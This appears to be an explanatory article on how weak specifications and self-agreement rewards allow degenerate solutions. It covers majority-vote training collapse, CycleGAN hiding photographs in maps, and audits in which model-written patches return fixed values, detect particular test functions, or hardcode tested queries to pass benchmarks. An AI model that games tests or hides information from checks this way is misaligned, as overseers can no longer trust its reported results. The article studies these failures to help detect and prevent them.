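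The system avoids this by not rewarding the proposer. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification, and the share that succeeds determines whether the specification is labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible. The proposer sees labelled examples and must write new specifications, a quarter of them for each level. A specification that any program satisfies would normally be labelled easy, so it would be a poor example for the proposer to follow when asked for a hard one.

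Two further rules limit the damage from trivial specifications that do appear. The system deletes duplicates, and it keeps at most one solution per specification for training, so an easy problem can't add ten copies of the same answer to the data. But deleting duplicates doesn't remove an always-true condition attached to a new function name.

The system also checks whether each specification is well formed. That check ignores the program, so it catches syntax and type errors but misses conditions that are too weak. Difficulty labels don't reveal weak conditions either, because a specification can be hard to prove and still omit something important. An illustration in the paper includes a familiar example of a weak specification, a sorting function whose only postcondition is that the output is sorted.

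The best evidence that the solver learned more than trivial programs is its performance on tasks the proposer didn't write. After training on invented problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 25.3% of a separate set of Verus tasks on its first attempt, compared with 11.0% for a model trained only on the original problems. Wilf and colleagues didn't report how many of the invented specifications were too weak, so it's unclear how much of the training was on problems that a program could solve by returning an empty list.

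## What happens when a model is rewarded only for agreeing with itself?

Some training methods use no specification or known answers and score a model only on whether its outputs agree with one another. This score is a metamorphic relation. Relations that involve only outputs permit constant functions, so a model that always gives the same output can get a perfect score. If the relation is a round trip, such as translating a sentence into another language and back, a model can get a perfect score by copying its input.

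### Image representations that ignore the image

An *encoder* is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, which other programs can use to recognise objects. To train one without labels, developers make two randomly altered views of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. They then train the encoder f to give both views, x₁ and x₂, the same representation. The simplest loss is ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖², the squared distance between the two representations. An encoder that gives every picture the same representation has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Researchers call this *representation collapse*.

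*Contrastive* methods prevent collapse, where the encoder gives every picture the same representation, by also requiring different pictures to have different representations. In one common form, the encoder's representations are used to pick out the second view of a picture from N candidates, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the right one. A constant encoder gives all the candidates the same representation, so p = 1/N and the loss is ln N, or about 5.5 for 256 candidates. The disadvantage of these methods is that they need many other pictures for comparison. According to Chen and He (2020) in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, the contrastive method SimCLR needs batches of around 4,096 pictures to work well.

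A *variance penalty* adds a term such as max(0, 1 − s) to the loss for each number in the representation, where s is that number's standard deviation across the batch. A constant encoder has s = 0, so it receives the full penalty on every number. An encoder can still avoid the penalty by computing one number that varies enough and repeating it throughout the representation, so a developer may also need to penalise numbers that duplicate each other.

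Chen and He's own method, SimSiam, uses neither safeguard. A small extra network, the *predictor*, uses the representation of one view to predict that of the other. Training treats the second representation as a fixed target and adjusts only the predicting side, an arrangement called *stop-gradient*. The two views then swap roles. To test the finished representations, Chen and He trained a simple classifier on them to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, where guessing gives 0.1% accuracy.

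| Version | Accuracy | Did the representation collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.7% | no |
| Without stop-gradient | 0.1% | yes |
| Without the predictor | 0.1% | yes |
| Predictor fixed at its random starting values | 1.5% | no, but training did not converge |

Without stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and the encoder gave every picture the same representation. Stop-gradient works only with the predictor. If the predictor is removed, the two halves of the loss together push the encoder in the same direction as training without stop-gradient, but half as hard.

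Unlike the other safeguards, stop-gradient leaves the constant encoder with the lowest possible loss. It changes only how training updates the encoder, and in these experiments the encoder did not become constant. Chen and He hypothesize that SimSiam in effect alternates between two easier problems. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes a similar effect in a classifier of handwritten digits. Without stop-gradient, the representations of different labels drew together late in training, but with it they stayed apart.

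### Language models that vote on their own answers

Training a language model on mathematics problems normally requires the right answers, but a *majority-vote reward* doesn't need them. The model answers each problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. This can help because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. But a model that answers "1" to every problem also gets the full reward.

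In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers per problem, and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers. On two of the three training sets, the model trained on majority votes did about as well as the copy, with roughly double the untrained model's accuracy on separate competition problems.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with the right answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the level that training with the right answers eventually reached, and then fell while the model's reward rose sharply. The same collapse happened with one of the easier sets when training went through it more than twice.

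After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded to every problem with a few random words and the final answer 1. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8, but the model wrote "espionage" and then 1. In a case from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained by majority vote still reasoned correctly but gave 0 as its final answer.

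Tuning the training settings delays the collapse but rarely prevents it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Accuracy rose and then fell under all five, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How the models failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

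*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared several models and subjects over long training runs. Majority voting stayed stable only for the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems.

### Why large training sets collapse and small ones do not

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems while keeping training at 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Even with 32 problems chosen so that almost every majority answer was wrong, the model improved on separate tests.

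When trained on few problems, the model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a given problem, but its answers can still differ between problems. Once all its answers to a problem agree, they receive equal rewards and training on that problem stops. This explains why the model settles on the majority answer to each problem, but not why it would settle on one answer for a large set of problems.

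Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that affect all the answers at once, such as a general preference for one number. Take yes/no problems with three sampled answers each, and let p be the probability that the model says "yes" to a given problem. The average push on that problem's logit is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Suppose p is 60% for half the problems and 40% for the rest. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in the shared parameters. If a chance shift raises the probabilities to 65% and 45%, the pushes become 0.068 and −0.025. The net push is now towards "yes", so the shift grows. If the probabilities start at 90% and 10%, a shift of the same size raises them to about 92% and 12%. The pushes are then 0.062 and −0.080, so the net push is towards "no" and reverses the shift. In this model, shared shifts grow while the probabilities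 lie between 21% and 79%.

Meanwhile, each problem is also moving towards its own majority answer, which eventually takes it out of that range. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, so this takes longer and the shared shift has more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀)),

where δ is the size of the first chance shift, λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, F₀ is the size of the initial push and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest possible push. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, for example, the threshold is about 170 problems if the model starts 60% sure of its preferred answers, and about 4,400 if it starts 75% sure.

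Ding tested the idea on a small network similar to a language model. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory could rank training runs by risk, but it underestimated how often they collapsed.

Shared parameters may also explain why majority voting works at first. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the updates that majority answers and right answers produce from the same responses. On five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, even though many of the majority answers were wrong. The wrong answers pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out across a batch, while the right answers pushed it in a common direction. In one model's first batch, the update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

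The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the correct rewards at random, the average update kept its direction, with a cosine of about 1 between old and new. When they chose which rewards to reverse by the length of the response, keeping the share the same, the cosine fell to 0.29. A general preference for the answer "1" is also an error with a common direction, so a larger batch would not cancel it.

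The training runs lasted only about 20 steps, too short to show the later collapse, and rewarding correct answers still worked better than rewarding agreement with the majority vote. On a set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority-vote reward and to 84.5% with the correct-answer reward.

### Which remedies held up

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on different test sets peaked at nearly the same training step, so measuring accuracy on 1% of the DAPO dataset, with known answers, was enough to choose when to stop. This keeps the early gains but doesn't allow further ones.

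Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, and accuracy did not collapse in three passes. It reached about the same level as training with the correct answers on the full set. Choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most also worked, and doing so requires no known answers. A possible reason, under Ding's theory, is that a model that starts out confident resists shared shifts. However, always answering "1" earns full reward on easy problems too, and Shafayat and colleagues say that accuracy could still collapse with longer training.

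Another of their remedies does lower the score of a constant answer. The untrained model votes once on every problem, and its answers are stored and used throughout training. A model that always answers "1" then earns a reward only where the stored answer is 1. Training was stable and reached accuracy comparable to that of ordinary voting. However, Wilson and colleagues found that stored answers, though nearly as accurate as fresh votes, produced much less of the update that the right answers would have given.

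*Co-rewarding* requires agreement between answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it. It stayed stable on two training sets where three other self-rewards collapsed. A constant answer still meets this requirement because it is the same for both versions, so the method must work by making the constant harder to reach. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly says that newer safeguards, which intervene before a wrong majority takes hold, reduce the reinforcement of errors but still base the reward on the model's own answers.

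Ding tried a bonus for varied answers across a batch of problems, which a model that always gives the same answer can't earn. The bonus stopped the small network from giving one answer to everything, but the network then collapsed into another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still suffered.

Checking the answer itself rules out more degenerate solutions than checking only for agreement. He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, so no single expression can solve every problem. The model checked its own expressions in a separate step. Its verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as it found expressions that it wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. Since the same model wrote and checked the expressions, it could in principle have learned to approve everything.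 Using a program to evaluate the arithmetic would remove that risk.

### Maps that contain the photograph

CycleGAN trains two image translators together. F turns an aerial photograph x into a map, and G turns a map into a photograph. The training data contain photographs and maps, but no example shows the right map for a photograph. Instead, the loss includes a penalty for any difference between G(F(x)) and x, and a matching penalty for the round trip that starts with a map. F and G could satisfy this perfectly by returning their inputs unchanged. To exclude that solution, separate networks check whether F's outputs look like real maps and G's look like real photographs, which unchanged inputs would not.

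Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. It restored details that were not visible in the map. One photograph had a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the restored photograph had the same dots. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found faint variation in areas that had looked blank.

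To test whether this variation carried the photograph, they added random noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 levels out of 256, too little to see, changed the restored photographs almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the restoration. Smoother noise had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was in the fine detail rather than the visible map.

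Chu and colleagues also edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

The round-trip condition is too strong for this task. Many photographs that differ in roof colour or in the position of a tree have the same correct map, so no translator that drew only an ordinary map could restore them all. Chu and colleagues propose giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, which would remove the need to hide it. They also suggest preventing the hiding, but they tested neither remedy. Judging by their noise test, one way to prevent it could be to add noise to each map during training before translating it back. A faint copy would then fail the round trip, although the network might learn to hide the information in a form that survives the noise.

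### Describing a program and writing it again

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) test language models on code with a round trip in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*. A model describes a piece of code in words. The researchers then delete the code, and the model rewrites it from the description and the surrounding file. The score is the share of rewritten pieces that pass the project's existing tests. Nobody has to write the descriptions by hand. On one standard benchmark, the scores correlated at 0.96 with the usual measure of coding ability.

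A model could get a perfect score by copying the code into the description and then copying it back. Allamanis and colleagues think ordinarily trained models are unlikely to do this, but say it could arise naturally if developers trained a model on the round-trip score. Their evaluation limits descriptions to 128 characters, which rules out copying longer pieces of code. But in one of their experiments the pieces ranged from 32 to 384 characters, so the shorter ones would fit.

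The researchers also guard against uninformative descriptions. Some code is easy to guess from its surroundings, so they repeat the second step with an empty instruction and subtract that score from the original to get the *forward lift*. DeepSeekCoder-33B scored 40.2% with its descriptions and 9.8% without them, a lift of 30.4 points. The small model PaLM 2-S scored 8.3% with its descriptions and 8.5% without, so its descriptions didn't help. Forward lift can't detect copying, because a copy of the code is extremely helpful to the model that has to rewrite it.

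Later work measures the length of a description relative to its code. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) had a model describe 11 files from a mathematics library, then had a separate run rewrite each file from its description without seeing the original. They found no word-for-word repetition of the originals in the rewritten files. Only one file passed all its tests every time, and its description was 1.57 times as long as the code. Requiring descriptions to be shorter than the code would exclude plain copies, but it would also have excluded this success. Across the 11 files, descriptions that were longer relative to the code tended to have higher scores (correlation 0.88).

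Arman and Molybog then tested whether descriptions help an agent fix real software bugs. When the agent couldn't see the source file, a description raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. A copy of the code would presumably help at least as much in that case. When the agent could see the file, descriptions didn't improve the results.

### What the remedies share

Most of these remedies add a requirement or limit that a constant output or a copy does not meet. Contrastive training requires different pictures to have different representations, a constant answer cannot match stored answers that differ from problem to problem, and a 128-character description has no room for a copy of a long piece of code. A constant output can still get a perfect score with stop-gradient, early stopping, easier problems or agreement across rephrased questions, so these remedies work only as long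 as training does not reach that solution.

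## How can one measure and close the gaps that a set of properties leaves?

A tester who can't prove that a specification permits only one program can still look for gaps by giving the checks something wrong and seeing whether they accept it. The wrong thing may be a hand-written degenerate program, an altered copy of a correct program, a second output found by a solver, or a prepared wrong answer. These methods differ greatly in how much work they take, and those that take less sometimes find gaps that the others miss.

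### A fixed set of degenerate programs

The easiest method is to keep a short list of degenerate programs and run every new set of properties on them. It takes minutes and doesn't require a correct program. Suppose the task is to merge two ordered lists of integers into one ordered list. The tester checks that the output is in order, that it is as long as the two inputs together, and that swapping the inputs doesn't change it.

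| Program | Output for [1, 4] and [2] | Ordered | Right length | Swapping has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the empty list | [] | yes | no | yes |
| Return the first list | [1, 4] | yes | no | no |
| Join the lists end to end | [1, 4, 2] | no | yes | no |
| Return zeros, as many as needed | [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | yes |
| Merge correctly | [1, 2, 4] | yes | yes | yes |

The program that returns zeros passes all the checks. It would fail an added check that each value occurs as often in the output as in the two inputs combined.

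For most functions, a useful list contains:

- at least two different constants of the right type, such as 0 and 1, because a relation may permit one and not the other
- the input unchanged or, if there are several inputs, each of them in turn
- the empty result
- an output of the right shape with blank contents, such as a list of zeros
- a program that always reports an error

The program that always fails mainly shows whether the test code skips crashed runs. Running the listed programs would also have exposed the early exit in the published sorting test, which let the empty list through. For a library, the tester should replace the functions both one at a time and all together, because a library in which every tree is empty can pass checks that a single faulty function would fail.

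The same idea works on outputs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* applied it to Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose graders score scientific results such as fitted parameters. The audit spoiled the reference solutions' outputs in fixed ways, such as scaling them, shuffling rows, cutting them short or filling them with a constant. It ran 780 spoiled outputs through the graders of 40 tasks. Thirty-five graders accepted nothing clearly wrong. Four accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond the stated precision. The last one checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when "not a number" replaced the location of every optimum. Language models that attacked these five graders did not get past any of them, so spoiling outputs found weaknesses that a more resource-intensive method had missed.

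A set of properties that rejects every program on the list can still be weak. For example, checking that f([1]) and f([2]) differ excludes every constant function but permits almost any program that reads its input. The list also doesn't include a merge that drops duplicates, and testing whether the properties catch that kind of fault requires running them on programs that are nearly right.

### Counting surviving mutants

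A tester can measure the gaps in a set of properties by making many mutants, which are altered copies of a correct program, and counting how many pass every property. Each mutant that passes, called a *survivor*, shows a gap unless it behaves exactly like the original.

Most tools make mutants by editing source code, for example by changing "≥" to ">". *FitSpec* (Braquehais and Runciman, 2016) describes a Haskell tool that doesn't need the source code. It makes mutants by changing the correct function's output for a few chosen inputs. Since it tries the smallest changes first, it can show the tester the simplest mutant that passes all the properties.

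In the FitSpec tutorial, the tester builds up a set of properties for a sorting function by looking at the simplest survivor at each step and adding a property that rejects it.

| Properties | Mutants tried | Survivors | Simplest survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 | turns [] into [0] |
| The empty list stays empty | 2,000 | 984 | turns [0] into [] |
| The same, and a one-element list stays unchanged | 500 | 134 | turns [0, 0] into [] |
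| The same, and the length stays the same | 500 | 12 | turns [0, 0] into [0, 1] |
| One-element lists, length, and the same set of values | 500 | 2 | turns [0, 1] into [1, 0] |

The last three runs used fewer mutants, so the shares are easier to compare than the counts. The shares fall from 100% to 49%, 27%, 2.4% and 0.4%. In the last step, the tester dropped the property about the empty list after the tool suggested that it follows from the property about length.

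The remaining survivor leaves [1, 0] out of order, so the next step is to check the order. Even then, a program can still pass with the wrong number of copies of a value. Braquehais and Runciman tried five properties, including order, length and the same set of values, and 3 of 4,000 mutants survived until the properties also required equal counts of each value.

A mutant with a small fault can survive because of a much larger gap in the properties. For a library of sets, Braquehais and Runciman wrote down the first eight properties that came to mind, and these rejected 93% of 750 mutants. The simplest survivor wrongly reported that {0} is a subset of the empty set. This led them to notice that no property required the subset test to return "false", so a test that always returned "true" would have passed. A later survivor added 1 to the empty set when asked to delete 0. The property for deletion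 required only that the deleted element be absent, which a function that always returns the empty set also satisfies. The 93% score was therefore a poor indicator of whether whole operations could be degenerate. After revision there were five properties, and no mutants survived.

### The mutants' blind spot

A set of properties can reject every mutant and still permit every constant function. Take a program that squares nonzero whole numbers from −10 to 10, and the single relation f(x) = f(−x). Suppose outputs can range from 0 to 100.

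If a mutant changes only the output for 3 from 9 to something else, the output for −3 is still 9, so the relation fails. The same argument applies to every other input. With 20 inputs and 100 wrong outputs for each, there are 2,000 mutants that change one output, and a test that covers all the inputs rejects them all. Of the 1.9 million mutants that change two outputs, only the 1,000 that change the outputs for x and −x to the same wrong value satisfy the relation.

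By this measure, f(x) = f(−x) specifies squaring almost perfectly. But it permits 101¹⁰ functions (about 10²⁰), including all 101 constant functions, because each of the ten pairs x and −x can share any output.

Relations between runs do well on such mutants because a small change leaves most outputs correct, so a relation can expose the altered output by comparing it with a correct one. This advantage has little to do with the task, and it disappears with a constant function, which leaves no correct output for the comparison.

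Braquehais and Runciman found the same problem in their own examples. They tested a function that merges two heaps, collections that give quick access to their smallest element. One property requires that merging h into the merger of h₁ and h₂ give the same result as merging h₁ into the merger of h and h₂. None of the tested mutants satisfied this property, so the tool reported that it alone was apparently a complete specification, even though a merge that always returns the empty heap also satisfies it.

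Another property passed the same test. It requires that inserting an element into the second heap before merging give the same result as inserting it into the merged heap. A merge that ignores the first heap and returns the second satisfies this property, because both results equal the second heap with the element inserted.

A similar case is the sorting property that adding x to a list and then sorting it gives the same result as inserting x at its place in the sorted list. No mutants survived this property, but a function that sorts correctly and then appends the largest storable integer passes it. That function is wrong on every list, unlike the tool's mutants, which are wrong on only a few.

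The tool lets testers add their own mutants, and once Braquehais and Runciman added the faulty sort, it correctly reported the property as incomplete. They suggest that future versions automatically generate constant functions and functions that return one of their arguments. Until a tool does this, testers can run the fixed list of degenerate programs as well. This is less of a problem with source-code mutants, because changing one line can affect every output and some tools replace a return value with a constant.

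### Asking for a second permitted output

If the specification is a formal postcondition, a solver can search for gaps without any mutants. With precondition P and postcondition R, the tester asks for an input x and outputs a and b such that

P(x), R(x, a), R(x, b) and a ≠ b.

If the solver finds a second output that satisfies the properties for some allowed input, that output is a concrete gap. The solver may instead prove that no allowed input has such an output, which means there is no gap. If it runs out of time, a gap may or may not exist.

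*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) includes a specification on which this would work well. A language model wrote it for a Java function that should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters alone. The precondition allows only characters from "A" to "z" in the standard character order, and the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter. A solver could return the input "a" with the outputs "A" and "B". If the tester repaired that part, the solver could next return the input "A" with any two characters as outputs, since the postcondition doesn't cover uppercase letters.

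The search considers every possible output, so it doesn't share the mutants' blind spot. But it covers only inputs that meet the precondition. In this example, the precondition wrongly excludes "+", which the function should return unchanged, and the search would never reveal this mistake. The solver would also find no second output if no input could meet the precondition, so the tester should first check that some input can meet it.

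For tasks with several right answers, the solver must look for two outputs that aren't equivalent. A metamorphic relation such as f(x) = f(−x) doesn't restrict any single output, so the solver would have to search for a second function instead, which is usually much harder.

Trying to verify code that depends on a specification can also expose gaps in that specification. Suppose the specification of a maximum function requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. A proof that searching the list for the maximum always finds it will then fail, because nothing guarantees that the result is in the list. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes specifications for C programs and, when a proof fails, can go back and strengthen the specification of an earlier function. A separate agent reviews specifications that have passed the proof checker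 and sends weak ones back for revision. On 50 programs from real projects, the system reached 96.8% precision and 89.0% recall in writing correct and strong specifications.

### Wrong outputs that the checks must reject

Preparing wrong outputs takes more work for each task, but doesn't require a solver to search through every possibility. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) altered correct examples to make a median of 12 such *negative tests* per task for *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean.

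One task is to remove the element at a given position, counting from zero. Removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The reference specification has three conditions, and each negative test breaks exactly one of them:

| Wrong output | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | The output is one element shorter than the input |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Elements before the position stay the same |
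| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Elements after the position move one place to the left |

If a model's specification omits one of these conditions, the matching test shows which one. Another test uses position 5, which the precondition must reject because it doesn't exist. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model in the 2025 study, wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strong for 52.3% of the tasks.

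Wang and colleagues measured how many gaps tests of this kind miss. They took specifications they had proved equivalent to a reference and weakened the postcondition by deleting or loosening a condition. The tests' prepared wrong outputs exposed 334 of the 415 weakened versions. In nearly all the other cases, no test included a wrong output that the weakened postcondition would accept.

A negative test for a metamorphic relation must contain the outputs of several runs. For a squaring function, the relation f(x) = f(−x) rejects the outputs 9 and 8 for the inputs 3 and −3, but it accepts 5 and 5, although both are wrong. A tester who prepares only mismatched pairs would miss this gap, so the tests should also include identical wrong outputs.

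### How strong are the specifications that models write?

Measures of a specification's strength can mislead. FormalBench, an earlier benchmark, makes mutants of a program and reports the share for which the proof fails. Misu and colleagues applied this measure to the function that swaps upper and lower case. The model's faulty specification scored 0.36. An exact one scored 0.94, short of 1 because 2 of the 33 mutants behave just like the original program. An empty specification, which permits any result, still scored 0.09 because a proof can fail for reasons unrelated to the specification, such as a range check in the altered code that the proof checker can't verify. Removing the faulty precondition raised the model's score only to 0.39, so the score is little help in deciding what to repair.

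Misu and colleagues instead report four scores. Two measure whether the precondition admits valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and two measure whether the postcondition accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. They examined 14,936 specifications that language models and older tools had written for Java programs and that a proof checker had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both accepted most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Coding agents that could see the four scores while they worked wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests they hadn't seen.

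In Wang and colleagues' study of Rust specifications, only 104 of 7,081 accepted programs had a precondition that no input could meet or a postcondition that was always true. Partial gaps were much more common. Tests with known right and wrong outputs rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs. Of those that passed all the tests, only 63.2% had a specification that the proof checker could prove equivalent to the reference.

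Wang and colleagues picked out 61 references that looked suspicious and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they restored a missing guarantee to one reference, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed the comparison were equivalent to it.

Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, tested models on 420 functions from 121 open-source projects in Python and Java. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if it held throughout the project's tests, and as complete if it also rejected every mutant of the function. There were about 24 mutants per function. The table gives the results of single attempts.

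| Model | Correct | Correct and complete | Share of correct sets that were complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 40% |

Claude's postconditions held more often than GPT-5's but less often rejected every mutant, so ranking by correctness alone would reward cautious conditions. Zhang and Zhai also examined 50 cases in which correct postconditions missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the conditions restricted the return value too loosely, for example by checking only its type or a rough range, and many constants would satisfy such conditions.

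Adding a short guide to the specification language fixed some of the errors. It raised the share of Claude's sets that were correct to 81.4%, but the share that were both correct and complete rose only to 28.3%.

### Attacking the checks

All these methods test a specification with wrong programs or outputs of a known kind. A tester can also search for anything wrong that passes, which is in effect what a model does in training. Ray recommends *fuzzing* a verifier before training, which means feeding it many automatically generated outputs and looking for wrong ones that it accepts. Running a lenient and a strict version of the verifier on the same outputs reduces the work, because a person can start with the outputs on which the two disagree. Ray also recommends reporting how often the verifier accepts an output, along with its mistakes, because a verifier that rejected every output would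 otherwise look perfect.

Ray's experiments covered mathematics, code and structured calls to software tools. Automated search, simple reinforcement learning and a limited number of queries to the verifier each produced outputs that earned high rewards but were mostly wrong.

The 2026 audit of coding environments used language models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must repair a real software project. The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the start of the reference fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. The audit ran the patches and compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first by text and then by behaviour on 6 to 12 inputs.

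With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs, but it was 21.8% when the audit counted only differences on inputs that the bug report described. One patch returned a fixed value, and another changed its behaviour only when it detected one of two particular test functions running. Because the share depends so much on the attacker, a low figure may mean only that the attack was weak.

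The comparison with the reference fix was essential. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see that fix, 28 of its 91 passing "wrong" patches were the reference fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes may be the right one.

Extensive repairs don't necessarily close the gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing tasks. The audit still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but only looked up the 16 queries that appeared in the tests.

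An attack shows what the tests permit, which can differ from what models submit when they try to solve the task. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, the audit checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That figure is a lower limit, because the audit counted a patch only if three model reviews agreed.

### Can language models supply the missing properties?

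A model may be able to write a good check for a problem that it can't solve. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 competition problems with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model solved 63% of the problems, but for 87% it wrote a property that distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones. On the hardest third, it solved 32% and wrote such a property for 76%.

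The Property-Generated Solver uses one agent to write a program and another to test it. In each round, the tester writes five properties and 64 inputs. It discards any property that contradicts the examples in the problem statement, then runs the program and reports the shortest input for which the program violates a remaining property. The first agent then revises the program, and the cycle runs for up to five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the system raised the share of problems solved from 64.4% to 76.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 63.1% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

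Discarding the properties that contradicted the examples helped more than adding the properties did. Starting from ordinary test feedback, reporting the shortest failing input added 2.8 percentage points. Adding unfiltered properties gained another 1.3, filtering them gained 3.1, and repeating the process over several rounds gained 4.9.

The properties missed about half of the wrong programs. At the start, 25.3% of the programs gave wrong answers on the benchmark's hidden tests. With the property checks added, 12.6% still gave wrong answers without breaking any property. The filter can't help with these, because it removes only properties that are too strong. It keeps a property that is always true, since such a property agrees with every example.

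*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) shows how checks can be too weak or too strict, using a program that merges overlapping time intervals. A model might check that the number of intervals is at least 0, which is always true. Or it might require that no intervals overlap before the merge, which fails on the inputs the program is meant to handle. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote checks for the intermediate steps of correct programs, it scored 0.90 for valid syntax and 0.63 for checks that held, but only 0.26 for rejecting mutants.

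Le-Anh and colleagues trained models to write properties, using checks that held for a correct program and rejected some of its mutants. This raised the score for rejecting mutants by up to 358% relative to the untrained models. They used only mutants that passed at least one test and failed at least one. A degenerate program that fails every test would therefore never enter the training data, although it could still pass the properties a model writes.

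Model-written properties seem to work best alongside ordinary example-based tests. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 programs with known bugs in unusual cases. Each kind found 11 of the bugs, and together they found 13. The researchers had removed any properties that contradicted the task description, so these results don't show how many false alarms a user would get.

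### Accepting the reference and rejecting the degenerate program

False alarms were the main problem when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to repair the weak ones found in the audit. The new tests were meant to reject particular wrong patches, but of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some had simple programming errors, such as importing a file from the wrong place, and another required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

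A new check should therefore be run before anyone relies on it, to confirm that it accepts the reference solution and rejects the degenerate program that prompted it. Asking a model to predict the result is not a good substitute for running the check. In four versions of the repair process, a model judged that 92 tests would block a wrong patch, and running the tests settled 61 of these cases.

| Result on the reference | Result on the wrong patch | Number of tests | Meaning |
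|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 31 | The test closes the gap |
| Pass | Pass | 16 | The test adds nothing against this patch |
| Fail | Not needed | 14 | The test is faulty or too strong |

In the version without a trial on the reference, the model reported repairing seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. The audit later applied both trials to 324 patches that the audit had judged wrong in a model's training data. It produced a working test for 290.

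Testing specifications only on the reference favours weak ones, because a specification that requires very little passes most easily. Houdini, an older tool that Misu and colleagues tested, starts with many candidate conditions and deletes every one that the proof checker refutes. Its specifications passed the proof checker for 94.2% of the programs in one benchmark, far more than any language model's. But across two benchmarks, 16.7% of its accepted specifications had no postcondition left.

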